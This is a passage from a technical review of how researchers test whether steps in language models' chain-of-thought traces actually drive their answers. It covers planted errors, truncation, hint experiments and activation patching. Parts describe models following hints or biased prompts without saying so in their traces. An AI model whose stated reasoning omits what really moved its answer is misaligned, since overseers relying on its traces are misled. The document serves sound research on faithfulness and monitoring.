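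Part of that score may be ordinary randomness, because the procedure compares each new answer with the original answer, not with answers from fresh continuations of the unaltered sentence. Suppose a model answers $36 in 80% of runs and $40 in the rest, with or without the mistake. Two independent runs will then disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even though the mistake has no effect. An experimenter can correct for this by sampling continuations from both versions of the sentence and comparing the two sets of answers. If the experimenter also starts from the model's own error and inserts a correction, the procedure becomes the test for a load-bearing error.

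In paraphrasing experiments, a model that isn't given the question rewords the beginning of the trace, and the tested model continues from there. The change in accuracy estimates the total effect of wording with the meaning held fixed. Accuracy barely changed on almost all tasks, which suggests that the wording did not carry useful information beyond its meaning. For a particular error, rewording is useful mainly as the control described earlier.

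In the filler-token test, the experimenter replaces the whole trace with a row of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question. Accuracy was no higher than with no text, and on two tasks it was slightly lower. This comparison isolates the benefit of having more tokens to compute with. It can't classify a step as load-bearing or inert, because the dots replace every step. The result is also from a 2023 model, and later models may make better use of such padding.

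Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by how often the trace changed the answer. On seven of the eight tasks, the trace changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for one with 175 billion. They conclude that larger models often reason less faithfully, but the measurement shows only that the larger model more often reached the same answer without the trace. For the same reason, an error in a trace is more likely to be inert when the question is easy for the model.

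### What "same answer" leaves out

If a mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored it or corrected it. Lanham and colleagues' scoring doesn't separate the two cases, and in both it treats the unchanged answer as a sign that the answer didn't depend on the trace. But a model that writes "no, that should be 12" and continues from the 12 is using its trace.

A multiple-choice test can count a mistake as ignored even when the model followed it. One of Lanham and colleagues' questions requires 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. The planted mistake changed the 24% to 20%, and the model calculated 6%, which was not an option. It chose 4.67%. The researchers present this as choosing the nearest option, but 7.2% is slightly nearer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, its answer would not have changed, and the test would have counted the mistake as ignored.

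Yee and colleagues used human annotators to distinguish ignored errors from corrected ones. They changed numbers in correct solutions to school word problems, kept only changes that would lead to a wrong answer if carried through, and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue the solutions. When a model still reached the right answer, annotators marked whether its output mentioned an error. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 had more recoveries that mentioned an error and fewer silent ones. For Claude 3 Opus, silent recoveries rose sharply and the others fell slightly. A score based only on the final answer would show the same trend for both models.

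Yee and colleagues call silent recoveries unfaithful, but their labels describe the text, not the model's computation. If "12 + 6 = 18" follows "3 × 4 = 14", the new line may be an accurate record of what the model then calculated, even though the model never explains the change from 14 to 12. Similarly, a correction announced in the text doesn't prove that the model used it.

A better score checks whether the model gives the answer that the edit implies, which separates following the edit from being thrown off by it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses puzzles in which a model looks up a chain of made-up names, so changing a name in one step leads to a known new answer. After such edits to its steps, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. The experimenter still has to read the continuations in the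 other cases to see whether the model ignored the edit or fixed it.

### Thinking drafts

Many reasoning models write a long draft before a separate, shorter answer. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted a step into such drafts that misstated the answer options, either by moving each option to the next letter or by corrupting the option the model had chosen. They counted a model as faithful if it explicitly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or if it followed the step and changed its conclusion to match, and as unfaithful if it kept its conclusion without writing a correction.

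Across six open models, the pass rate averaged 46% to 58% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 49% to 68% on simpler factual questions. The form of the inserted step made a large difference. When the researchers moved the option letters on GPQA, the model QwQ passed 40% of the time if the step read like ordinary progress and 69% if it read like a change of mind.

In causal terms, this is the total effect of adding a step, whereas a correction replaces one. The rates also don't show what share of ordinary errors matters. Xiong and colleagues chose steps that any attentive reader of the draft should react to, but many errors, such as a false remark about how many boxes the loose pens would fill, call for no reaction. A model can also fail by sensibly looking up the true options in the question without saying so.

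The researchers also changed the conclusion at the end of a draft, then compared the model's immediate answer with the one it gave after writing its usual explanation. For most of the models, the two answers differed in about 30% of GPQA cases. The rate may be lower for drafts with an untouched conclusion, but it shows why transplants need checking against ordinary continuations.

Xiong and colleagues use the term "draft reliance" for how often a model gives the same answer with and without an explanation, but the term can be misleading. QwQ had the highest draft reliance on GPQA, at 84%, yet its answer matched the draft's altered conclusion only 20% of the time. It may have relied on the earlier reasoning or gone back to the question. A wrong conclusion in a draft can therefore be inert even when the "reliance" score is high.

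### LIFT's three scores

Swaroop and colleagues replace a step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, reworded to fit the style of the trace. They then measure how far the log probability of the original answer falls:

score = log *p*(original answer | original trace) − log *p*(original answer | changed trace).

A score of 0.59 means that the original answer is about 1.8 times less probable than before. The researchers calculate the score in three ways. If the model rewrites everything after the changed step, the score is a total effect on the log scale. If the later text stays unchanged, the score is the natural direct effect, because that text is what the model wrote after the original step. The third version removes the step and everything after it, as in early answering. The table gives average scores for models trained only for accuracy, on two sets of school word problems.

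| Model and task | Later text rewritten | Later text kept | Step and later text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 1.04 | 2.05 | 2.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.30 | 2.54 |

For Qwen3-4B, about half of the total effect remains when the later text is fixed. Swaroop and colleagues write that rewriting the later text typically gives the higher score, but for Mistral-7B on SVAMP it gives only about half the score of keeping it. The indirect effect there is 1.04 − 2.05 = −1.01, so the new text must have undone part of the damage. The last column is larger in every row because it includes the loss of every later step.

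Replacing an error with an irrelevant fact is a poor substitute for correcting it. If "143 − 61 = 82" replaces "3 × 4 = 14", the answer of $40 will probably become less likely, which shows that the step influenced it. But the score doesn't measure whether the model would then reach $36.

LIFT trains models to raise these scores. The training data are traces in which the model continued from an irrelevant fact and its original answer became less likely. When Swaroop and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on such traces without the right answers, its score on GSM8K rose from 0.58 to 3.14 and its accuracy fell from 90% to 39%. With the right answers included, the score was 1.33 and accuracy was 87%. A model that depends more on each step is probably also more easily misled by a wrong one, so a higher score can mean that more of its errors are load-bearing.

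### Steps the model uses and steps it ignores

Steps that back each other up, like redundant errors, can look unimportant when tested one at a time. Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe such steps as joined by "or", because either is enough. They describe steps as joined by "and" when the answer needs them together. In a correct pen trace, "3 × 4 = 12" and the check "4 + 4 + 4 = 12" are joined by "or".

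Their True-Thinking Score, introduced in Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, covers both cases. The researchers slightly change the numbers in a step, have the model answer immediately after it, and record the change in its confidence in its original final answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

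Suppose altering the check lowers the model's confidence in $36 from 0.97 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are altered. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255, so the check counts as used, even though it would seem unused from the first comparison alone.

Steps with a score of 0.005 or less count as decorative. On competition-style mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps met that definition, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, which is good evidence that the model could do without those steps once they had been written.

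However, an error in a decorative step may still affect the final answer. The model answers straight after the step, so the score measures only the step's direct effect. It can miss a plan that takes effect through later working, as in the binary-digits example. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, perhaps partly because a late step needs little further working to affect the answer.

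Like the importance score in *Thought Anchors*, this score doesn't distinguish changes toward the correct answer from other changes. If a random change turns the 14 in the pen example into 16, the answer may move from $40 to $44, and the step gets a high score even though both answers are wrong. Only a change to 12 would show that the error was load-bearing. A low score also doesn't prove that a step is an unfaithful report, because the model may have worked out the 12 internally before writing it down and no longer need the text.

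One of their findings concerns errors that a trace corrects in words. When the researchers altered the numbers before a correct self-check, the model sometimes gave the wrong answer despite the check. So a written correction such as "no, that should be 12" doesn't establish that an error is inert, and the experimenter still has to look at the answers.

### Hints and other unstated causes

Hint experiments test more directly whether a trace shows what produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues describe one from 2023 in which biased examples in the prompt swayed the model's answers, but the model gave other reasons in its traces. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" and, when the model switched to the hinted option, checked whether the trace mentioned using the hint. *Thought Branches* used similar hints to show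 how a bias spreads through a trace.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used an automated research system to repeat the 2025 experiment on thirty models. All of them still followed some wrong hints, and all acknowledged following wrong hints more often than right ones. These rates depend heavily on which model judges the traces, since two judge models disagreed widely about the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. For several newer models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such hints much more often than other models do.

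A model's answer can have an unstated cause even when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both, sometimes by citing different release dates for the same film. By the researchers' criteria, this happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. They note that consistent behaviour is necessary for faithful internal reasoning but doesn't prove it.

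These experiments detect causes that the trace leaves out, so they don't show whether an error in the trace is load-bearing or inert. Suppose the pen question adds "a colleague thinks the answer is $40", and the model writes "3 × 4 = 14" and reaches $40. If the hint had fixed the model's answer at $40 from the start, the model may still reach $40 by another route after the 14 is corrected, and the error is inert. If the hint only prompted the slip, the correction may give $36, and the error is load-bearing. The hint is missing from the trace in both cases. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to leave the hint in the question, correct the 14 and rerun the model.

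### What each test supports

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What the score measures | What it supports about one particular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering, or LIFT with later text removed | Cuts the trace at a chosen point | Change in the answer or its probability | Whether the removed text matters as a block |
| Adding mistakes | Replaces a sentence with a wrong one; the model continues | How often the answer differs from the original | The total effect of that planted mistake, once ordinary variation is subtracted |
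| Paraphrasing | Rewords the start of the trace | Accuracy | Whether rewording alone changes answers; a control for a correction |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the trace with dots | Accuracy | Nothing |
| Step inserted in a thinking draft | Adds a misleading restatement of the options | Whether the model's reaction and conclusion agree | Whether the model followed, fixed or ignored that inserted step |
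| Altered draft conclusion | Changes the end of the draft | Whether the final answer matches it | Whether a wrong conclusion survives into the answer |
| LIFT, later text rewritten | Replaces a step with an irrelevant fact | Drop in the original answer's log probability | That the step influences the answer, but not that correcting it would help |
| LIFT, later text kept | The same, with the rest of the trace fixed | The same | Whether the step has an influence that bypasses the later text |
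| True-Thinking Score | Shifts numbers in the step, with earlier steps intact and then altered | Change in confidence in an immediate answer | Whether the step affects an immediate answer; a low score does not make an error inert |
| Hints and reversed questions | Adds a hint, or reverses the question | Whether the trace accounts for what moved the answer | That the trace may omit a cause; no verdict on a stated error |

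## Planted errors and a model's own errors

In most of the faithfulness experiments, researchers planted an error by writing a wrong step into a trace, usually one that had reached the right answer. Planted errors are easier to study than a model's own because researchers don't have to find them first. But developers need to fix the errors that models make themselves, so it matters whether results from planted errors also apply to those.

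The same text has the same effect on a model whoever wrote it. Planted errors can therefore affect a model differently from its own errors only because experimenters plant kinds of errors that models seldom make, or plant them in places where models seldom make errors.

### How often planted errors spread

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a planted error turns a right answer into a wrong one. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps, and then did the following:

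1. They chose a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace.
2. They made it wrong. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two sets, they used five kinds of misleading text, such as confidently asserting a wrong option.
3. They deleted everything after the wrong step and had the model continue to an answer.

If the new answer was wrong, they counted the error as having spread. If it was right, they used keyword rules and a judge model, Claude Haiku, to record whether the model had corrected the error in its text or ignored it. The table covers 21,238 continuations.

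| Questions | Accuracy before the edit | Ignored | Corrected | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model always wrote its single most likely continuation, so without the edit it should have repeated its correct answer. The last column therefore estimates the total effect of planting an error, but from only one continuation per edit.

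The "ignored" and "corrected" columns are much less reliable. When Jia and Mu gave the judge four different sets of instructions, the share of right-answer continuations it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them, but their consensus matched the published labels on only 76.0%. In most of the mismatches, the published label was "corrected" but the annotators saw no correction, so the published correction rates are probably too high.

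The researchers repeated the experiment on two other small models. The table gives the share of errors that spread, with each model's original accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama shows the same order as Gemma, with higher rates throughout. The DeepSeek model has much lower rates, which Jia and Mu attribute to training that encourages self-checking. But they planted the errors in the steps it writes *after* its thinking draft. If the untouched draft was still in context, as it normally would be, the model could have taken the right answer from it.

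### How much difficulty explains

Jia and Mu conclude that errors spread more often on questions that are harder for the model, and that the kind of edit matters little. Their best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all have the same format and five kinds of edit. Errors spread in 7.5% of continuations on high-school psychology, where accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% on college mathematics, where accuracy was 36%.

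Their regression on 28,584 continuations attributes 98.8% of the explained deviance to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model predicts yes-or-no outcomes, here whether each error spread. Both percentages are shares of the deviance that the regression explains, which is only about 11% of the total, judging by the published rates. Low figures are normal for yes-or-no outcomes, but difficulty clearly doesn't determine whether a particular error will spread.

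The kind of edit can also matter a great deal. The table compares GSM8K with multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number or operation changed | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

On multistep arithmetic, the kind of edit makes a difference of 46 points. Moving from GSM8K to multistep arithmetic adds about 61 points when the edit changes a number, but only 12 when it adds misleading text. The interaction is

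64.5 − 18.6 − 3.9 + 6.5 = 48.5 points,

so most of the damage comes from the combination of hard arithmetic and a wrong number. Jia and Mu say that changed numbers matter only when the task is itself arithmetic. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, errors spread slightly less often after changed numbers than after misleading text.

The kind of edit accounts for such a small share in the regression partly because the data are unbalanced. About 86% of the continuations follow misleading text and only 5% come from multistep arithmetic, so even a very large effect in that 5% adds little to the total.

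The ordering of the difficulty levels also biases the regression towards finding an effect of difficulty. The levels, from easiest to hardest, are GSM8K, MMLU, the rest of BIG-Bench Hard, and multistep arithmetic. The hardest level contains only edits that changed numbers, so the extra damage from those edits can appear in the regression as an effect of difficulty. Jia and Mu call multistep arithmetic harder than the average BIG-Bench Hard task but give no accuracy for it. With misleading text, it had the third-lowest rate of the 18 tasks they list.

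They also tried other versions of the regression. Merging the top two levels lowers difficulty's share to 97.1%, and entering difficulty before the kind of edit lowers it to 96.7%. The share is therefore stable across these versions, but they all use the same mix of edits and questions.

Accuracy also doesn't predict how often errors spread across models and tasks very well. Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard and Llama on GSM8K had similar accuracy, at 57.9% and 55.3%, but errors spread in 40.9% of continuations in one case and 12.4% in the other. The safer conclusion is that errors spread more often on harder questions of the same type, and that how much more often depends on whether the edit damages something the answer needs.

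### Wrong answers with other causes

Some errors on BIG-Bench Hard were wrongly labeled as having spread. In a random sample of 25 continuations, 11 errors had spread according to the published labels (44%), but only 6 according to the human annotators (24%). The program that extracted the answers had misread some correct ones, for example by picking up a stray letter "A".

On MMLU, the annotators found that 4 of 27 errors had spread (15%). The 9-point difference between the two sets has a 95% interval from about −12 to +31, so these samples don't confirm that errors spread more often on BIG-Bench Hard. The multistep arithmetic results probably don't have this problem, because the program compares whole numbers there, but the annotators did not check the edits that changed numbers.

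Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, 7,691 out of 11,390, which causes a different problem. On hard questions, more of those answers will be right by chance. Suppose a model reliably answers 20 of 100 four-option questions and picks at random on the other 80. It gets about 40 right, half of them by chance. If any disturbance to the trace makes it pick at random again, about 15 of the 20 chance answers become wrong, and errors seem to spread in 15 of 40 cases (38%). For a model that reliably answers 92 of the 100, the same calculation gives less than 2%. Apparent spreading would then rise steeply with difficulty even if the content of the planted errors had no effect on the answers.

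The mildest edit, contradicting a premise, gives a rough limit on this effect. It led to wrong answers in 8.5% of continuations on MMLU and 32.4% on BIG-Bench Hard. If all five kinds of misleading text disturb the model about equally, renewed guessing can explain at most 8.5 of the 22.3 points on MMLU. On BIG-Bench Hard, guessing and misread answers together could explain up to 32.4 of the 40.9 points. A harmless rewording would measure the disturbance directly, but every edit was meant to make the step wrong.

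### Right answers after a wrong conclusion

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors at the start of a model's chain of thought. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a short opening that stopped right after an arithmetic error such as "3 + 4 = 6", and the tested model continued from there. The researchers then checked the chain of thought's conclusion and the final answer separately.

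On GSM8K, three DeepSeek R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in the draft but then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within the draft less than 6% of the time. In one example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for baking, and she sells the rest at $2 each. After the planted error "3 + 4 = 6", the model concluded in the draft that she makes $20. It then wrote a new solution with 3 + 4 = 7 and answered $18, without mentioning the change.

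Phan and colleagues report that R1-8B recovered from a wrong draft in 1.9% of its unedited GSM8K traces. Only 17.5% of the unedited traces had a wrong conclusion to recover from, so the recovery rate among them was 1.9/17.5, or about 11%. The table gives this recovery rate for all four models. Its planted-error column is approximate because it relies on the published correction rates.

| Model | Unedited traces with a wrong conclusion | Right answer after a wrong conclusion, unedited | Right answer after a wrong conclusion, planted error |
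|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 17.5% | 11% | 55–59% |
| R1-14B | 7.3% | 7% | 77–82% |
| R1-32B | 5.5% | 9% | 74–79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 5% | about 35% |

The gap is smaller than the one between 1.9% and 55%, but still at least fivefold. The rates for unedited traces are based on few recoveries. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so R1-8B recovered about 25 times, and R1-14B and R1-32B about 7 times each.

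### Why the recovery rates differ

The planted errors may have been in easier questions than the models' own errors. Phan and colleagues planted an error in every question, including the large majority that the models normally solve, whereas a model's own wrong conclusions occur mostly on questions it finds hard. Suppose a model can solve 95 of 100 questions and never solves the other 5. If it recovers from a planted error on 70 of the 95 and on none of the 5, its recovery rate for planted errors is 70%. Its own wrong conclusions all occur on the 5 questions it never solves, so its recovery rate for those is 0%, even though it responds to both kinds of error in the same way. An experimenter could check this explanation by comparing recovery rates only on questions with similar success rates.

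Planted errors and a model's own errors also differ in kind. A planted error such as "3 + 4 = 6" is easy to repair by redoing the addition. A model's own wrong conclusion may come from misreading the question, and the model may well misread it again when it writes the final answer. Results from Yee and colleagues (2024) support the idea that the kind of error matters. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, where the model could copy it, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice.

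A third possibility is that the models react to text they did not write. GPT-5 wrote the openings in the experiment by Phan and colleagues, so they may have been unusual for the tested model. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* gives an example in which a model responds "Wait" to a correct step from another model. Yee and colleagues also found that garbling ten characters before an error made all three of their models recover more often. Signs of tampering can therefore make a model more alert to errors.

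An experimenter can avoid planting foreign text by resampling a step until the model itself writes a wrong value, then continuing from that on-policy error. If recovery is much lower than with planted errors on the same questions, the origin of the text matters. If recovery hardly changes, the questions or the kind of error are more likely explanations.

### The masked-question control

Phan and colleagues tested whether the models ignored the draft and solved the problem again from the question. They removed the question and had the models answer from the faulty draft alone. The table shows the share of all GSM8K traces in which a wrong conclusion still led to a right answer.

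| Model | Question present | Question removed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 41.4% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 62.0% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% |

The researchers conclude that the models were not just ignoring the draft. The control shows that the models didn't need the original question, but the faulty draft often restates the information required to solve it. In the egg problem, the draft still gives the 16 eggs, the 3 for breakfast, the 4 for baking and the $2 price, so the model can discard the 6 and recalculate. The control therefore doesn't rule out that the model solved the problem again, and it doesn't show that the model noticed the error.

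Another variant suggests that the models recover by solving the problem again. When the researchers ended the draft immediately after the planted error, the four models still reached the right answer in 67% to 81% of cases on GSM8K. They had room to work out the whole problem in the final answer. They are unlikely to have relied on memory of the published questions, because they also often recovered on newly written ones, at 49% for Qwen3-4B and 69% to 72% for the R1 models.

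Changing the inputs as well as the result would show which numbers a model uses. In the pen example, an experimenter could plant "3 × 5 = 14" while the question still says 3 boxes of 4. Each source then leads to a different answer:

- From the question, 12 + 6 = 18 pens and $36.
- From the inputs in the trace, 15 + 6 = 21 pens and $42.
- From the wrong result in the trace, 14 + 6 = 20 pens and $40.

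Phan and colleagues argue that the models have a hidden ability to detect errors. They averaged the activations during final answers that followed a faulty draft, then subtracted the average for ordinary final answers. Adding the difference to Qwen3-4B's activations as it wrote raised its accuracy after planted GSM8K errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting the difference lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

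The effect on ordinary problems was much smaller. On unedited MATH-500 problems, adding the difference changed the four models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points, though there was little room to improve. On two harder competitions with 30 problems each, no model's score rose by more than two problems. The researchers suggest that the difference captures arithmetic checking, while failures on harder problems come from missing knowledge. If so, adding it helps models with planted slips but not with many of their own errors.

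### Near-perfect recovery and frequent failure

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* found near-perfect recovery in most cases. The researchers edited correct traces from nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters and sampled eight continuations after each edit. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight were right. After up to five wrong steps, with the model's own reasoning between them, the two strongest models were still robust on more than 99% of problems.

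The choice of problems helps explain this result. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, so that failures would come from the edits, but this leaves out the questions on which models' own errors are most common. Some of the planted errors may also have been harmless. The paper's example of a wrong step actually restates a condition from the question correctly.

Rewording the earlier trace did more harm overall than adding a wrong step. The rewording removed expressions of doubt, and the models then wrote fewer of their own.

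*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took complete wrong traces written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and inserted them into the thinking drafts of five related models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the errors were natural but not the models' own. All five models struggled to recover. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but accuracy remained well below what the models achieved when starting from scratch.

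The two results are compatible. In the robustness study, the trace contained one wrong step and was otherwise sound. Yang, Lee and colleagues gave the tested model a whole argument that ended in a wrong answer, on questions that the smaller model had failed at least once. Their setup is closer to a failed trace that a developer might find, although the tested model did not make the errors itself.

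### Larger models and their own traces

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, used models' own traces without planting errors. They cut the traces three quarters of the way through and had the same model continue each one. The table shows how often their largest model, GPT-OSS-120B (an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters), gave the same answer again on problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

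| Benchmark | Right answer returned | Same wrong answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 87.8% | 48.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8% | 56.7% |

Across all five models and four benchmarks, the same wrong answer returned 14% to 62% of the time, so the final answer in failed traces was often not yet settled at the cut, even for the largest model. But the new answer may also be wrong, and some cuts may come before the error that caused the failure. Iwase and colleagues use the difference between the columns to weight votes among many answers, so they did not need to locate errors. To test whether an error was load-bearing, they would also have had to continue from a corrected step.

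### Training on planted errors

If planted errors were like a model's own errors, training a model to recover from planted ones should also raise its ordinary accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems, some of which came with a flawed first step. They rewarded the model only for a correct final answer.

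On 100 test problems with a planted error, this model scored 24%, compared with 19% for a model trained without flawed steps and 20% for the untrained model. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and treating the scores as independent gives the 5-point difference a 95% interval from about −6 to +16, though Amjith and colleagues call the improvement substantial. They also claim that ordinary training makes models less robust, but the 19% and 20% scores behind that claim differ by one problem.

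On problems without a planted error, both trained models scored 41%. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that practice on planted errors helped the model with its own errors, though it is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### Starting from the model's own errors

To find out which of a model's own errors affect its answers, an experimenter should start with traces the model wrote without interference and correct the errors in them. The traces should include both wrong answers and right answers with an error in the working, preferably on questions the model sometimes solves.

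Planted errors are well suited to testing how well a model copes with wrong text from elsewhere. Jia and Mu point out that an AI agent can receive such text from a software tool, a retrieved document or another agent. Researchers should report the results of these tests separately from those for the model's own errors, because the two address different questions.

An experimenter who has too few of the model's own errors can plant wrong steps that the model sometimes writes at that point. The experiment should also include questions that the model often fails. Each planted error needs a harmless rewording as a control, and the experimenter should sample many continuations of both. To check whether the planted errors are a fair substitute, the experimenter can correct a small sample of the model's own errors on questions of similar difficulty and compare the total effects.

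## Activation patching on a wrong step

The experiments so far change a trace's text and record what the model writes next. In activation patching, the experimenter instead copies activations, the model's internal numbers, from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Patching a wrong step can show which parts of the model carry the wrong value to the next line.

### The procedure on the pen example

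Suppose a trace reads "3 × 4 = 14. Adding the 6 loose pens gives", and the model is about to write 20. After the corrected step it would write 18. The experiment has four steps:

1. The model reads the corrected trace, and the experimenter saves its activations at the token "12" in every layer.
2. The model reads the wrong trace, and the experimenter records how strongly it favours 20 over 18.
3. The model reads the wrong trace again. At one chosen layer, the experimenter overwrites the activations at "14" with those saved from "12", and the model finishes its calculation from there.
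4. The experimenter records how far the prediction has moved towards 18, then repeats step 3 at other layers.

Overwriting the activations before the first layer has the same effect as editing the text. By a later layer, the model has already processed the 14, and attention may have copied information about it to later tokens. Once all the information used later has been copied, a patch at the original position no longer affects the output. Comparing results across layers therefore shows roughly where in the network this copying happens.

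The two traces must line up token by token, because the experimenter copies activations from a position in one run to the same position in the other. "12" and "14" line up if the model treats each as one token. The correction "3 × 4 = 12, not counting the loose pens" breaks the alignment because its extra words shift every later token. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing key tokens with similar ones of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". An equal-length replacement is easy to find for a wrong number but rarely possible for a wrong plan.

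Some researchers avoid the need for a matching text by adding random noise to the tokens of interest. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token swaps on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. Noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as strongly as token swaps did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, which disrupts the mechanism they want to study.

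### Choosing a metric

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A common metric is the logit difference, here the logit of 18 minus the logit of 20. The values in the table are invented.

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Corrected trace | 4 |
| Wrong trace | −2 |
| Wrong trace, with activations from the corrected one | 1 |
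| Corrected trace, with activations from the wrong one | 3 |

Zhang and Nanda scale the result so that 0 means no change from the wrong trace and 1 means full recovery:

recovery = (patched − wrong) / (corrected − wrong) = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

The share of the gap that the patch recovers depends on the metric. If 18 and 20 are the only plausible tokens, these logit differences give 18 a probability of 0.98 in the corrected trace, 0.12 in the wrong one and 0.73 after the patch. Measured by probability, the patch recovers about 71% of the gap. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that push the model away from the right token when that token's probability is already close to zero and has little room to fall.

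In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers copied activations between pairs of arithmetic problems that differed in whether a 1 is carried into a column. With 15 pairs, the patch made the model favour the predicted new digit in 42.2% of cases, but it never produced the complete predicted answer. Neither metric measures how often the model answered incorrectly.

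### Patching in both directions

In the last two rows of the table, putting the corrected activations into the wrong trace moves the logit difference by 3 points, but the reverse patch moves it by only 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the right output, and noising tests whether they are necessary to maintain it.

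Correcting activations and corrupting them can lead to opposite conclusions when a trace states a number twice. Suppose the model writes 18 only if both copies of the number are 12. Corrupting one copy's activations then breaks the output, but if both copies are wrong, correcting only one doesn't restore the 18. If instead one correct copy is enough, correcting one restores the 18 and corrupting one does nothing. An experimenter who runs only one of these tests could wrongly conclude that a copy is irrelevant.

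A successful denoising patch also doesn't show where the correct value came from. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a late layer's activations already reflect everything the earlier layers did in the run that supplied them. Overwriting the last layer's activations at "gives" would restore the 18 every time, because the model has already calculated it by that layer in the supplying run. A transplant whose later text already states the answer has a similar problem.

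### Patching as mediation analysis

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated parts of a language model as mediators. In one of their examples, GPT-2 completes "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They measured the natural indirect effect through a neuron by leaving "nurse" in the text but giving the neuron the value it takes after "man". They measured the natural direct effect by changing the word and keeping the neuron at its original value.

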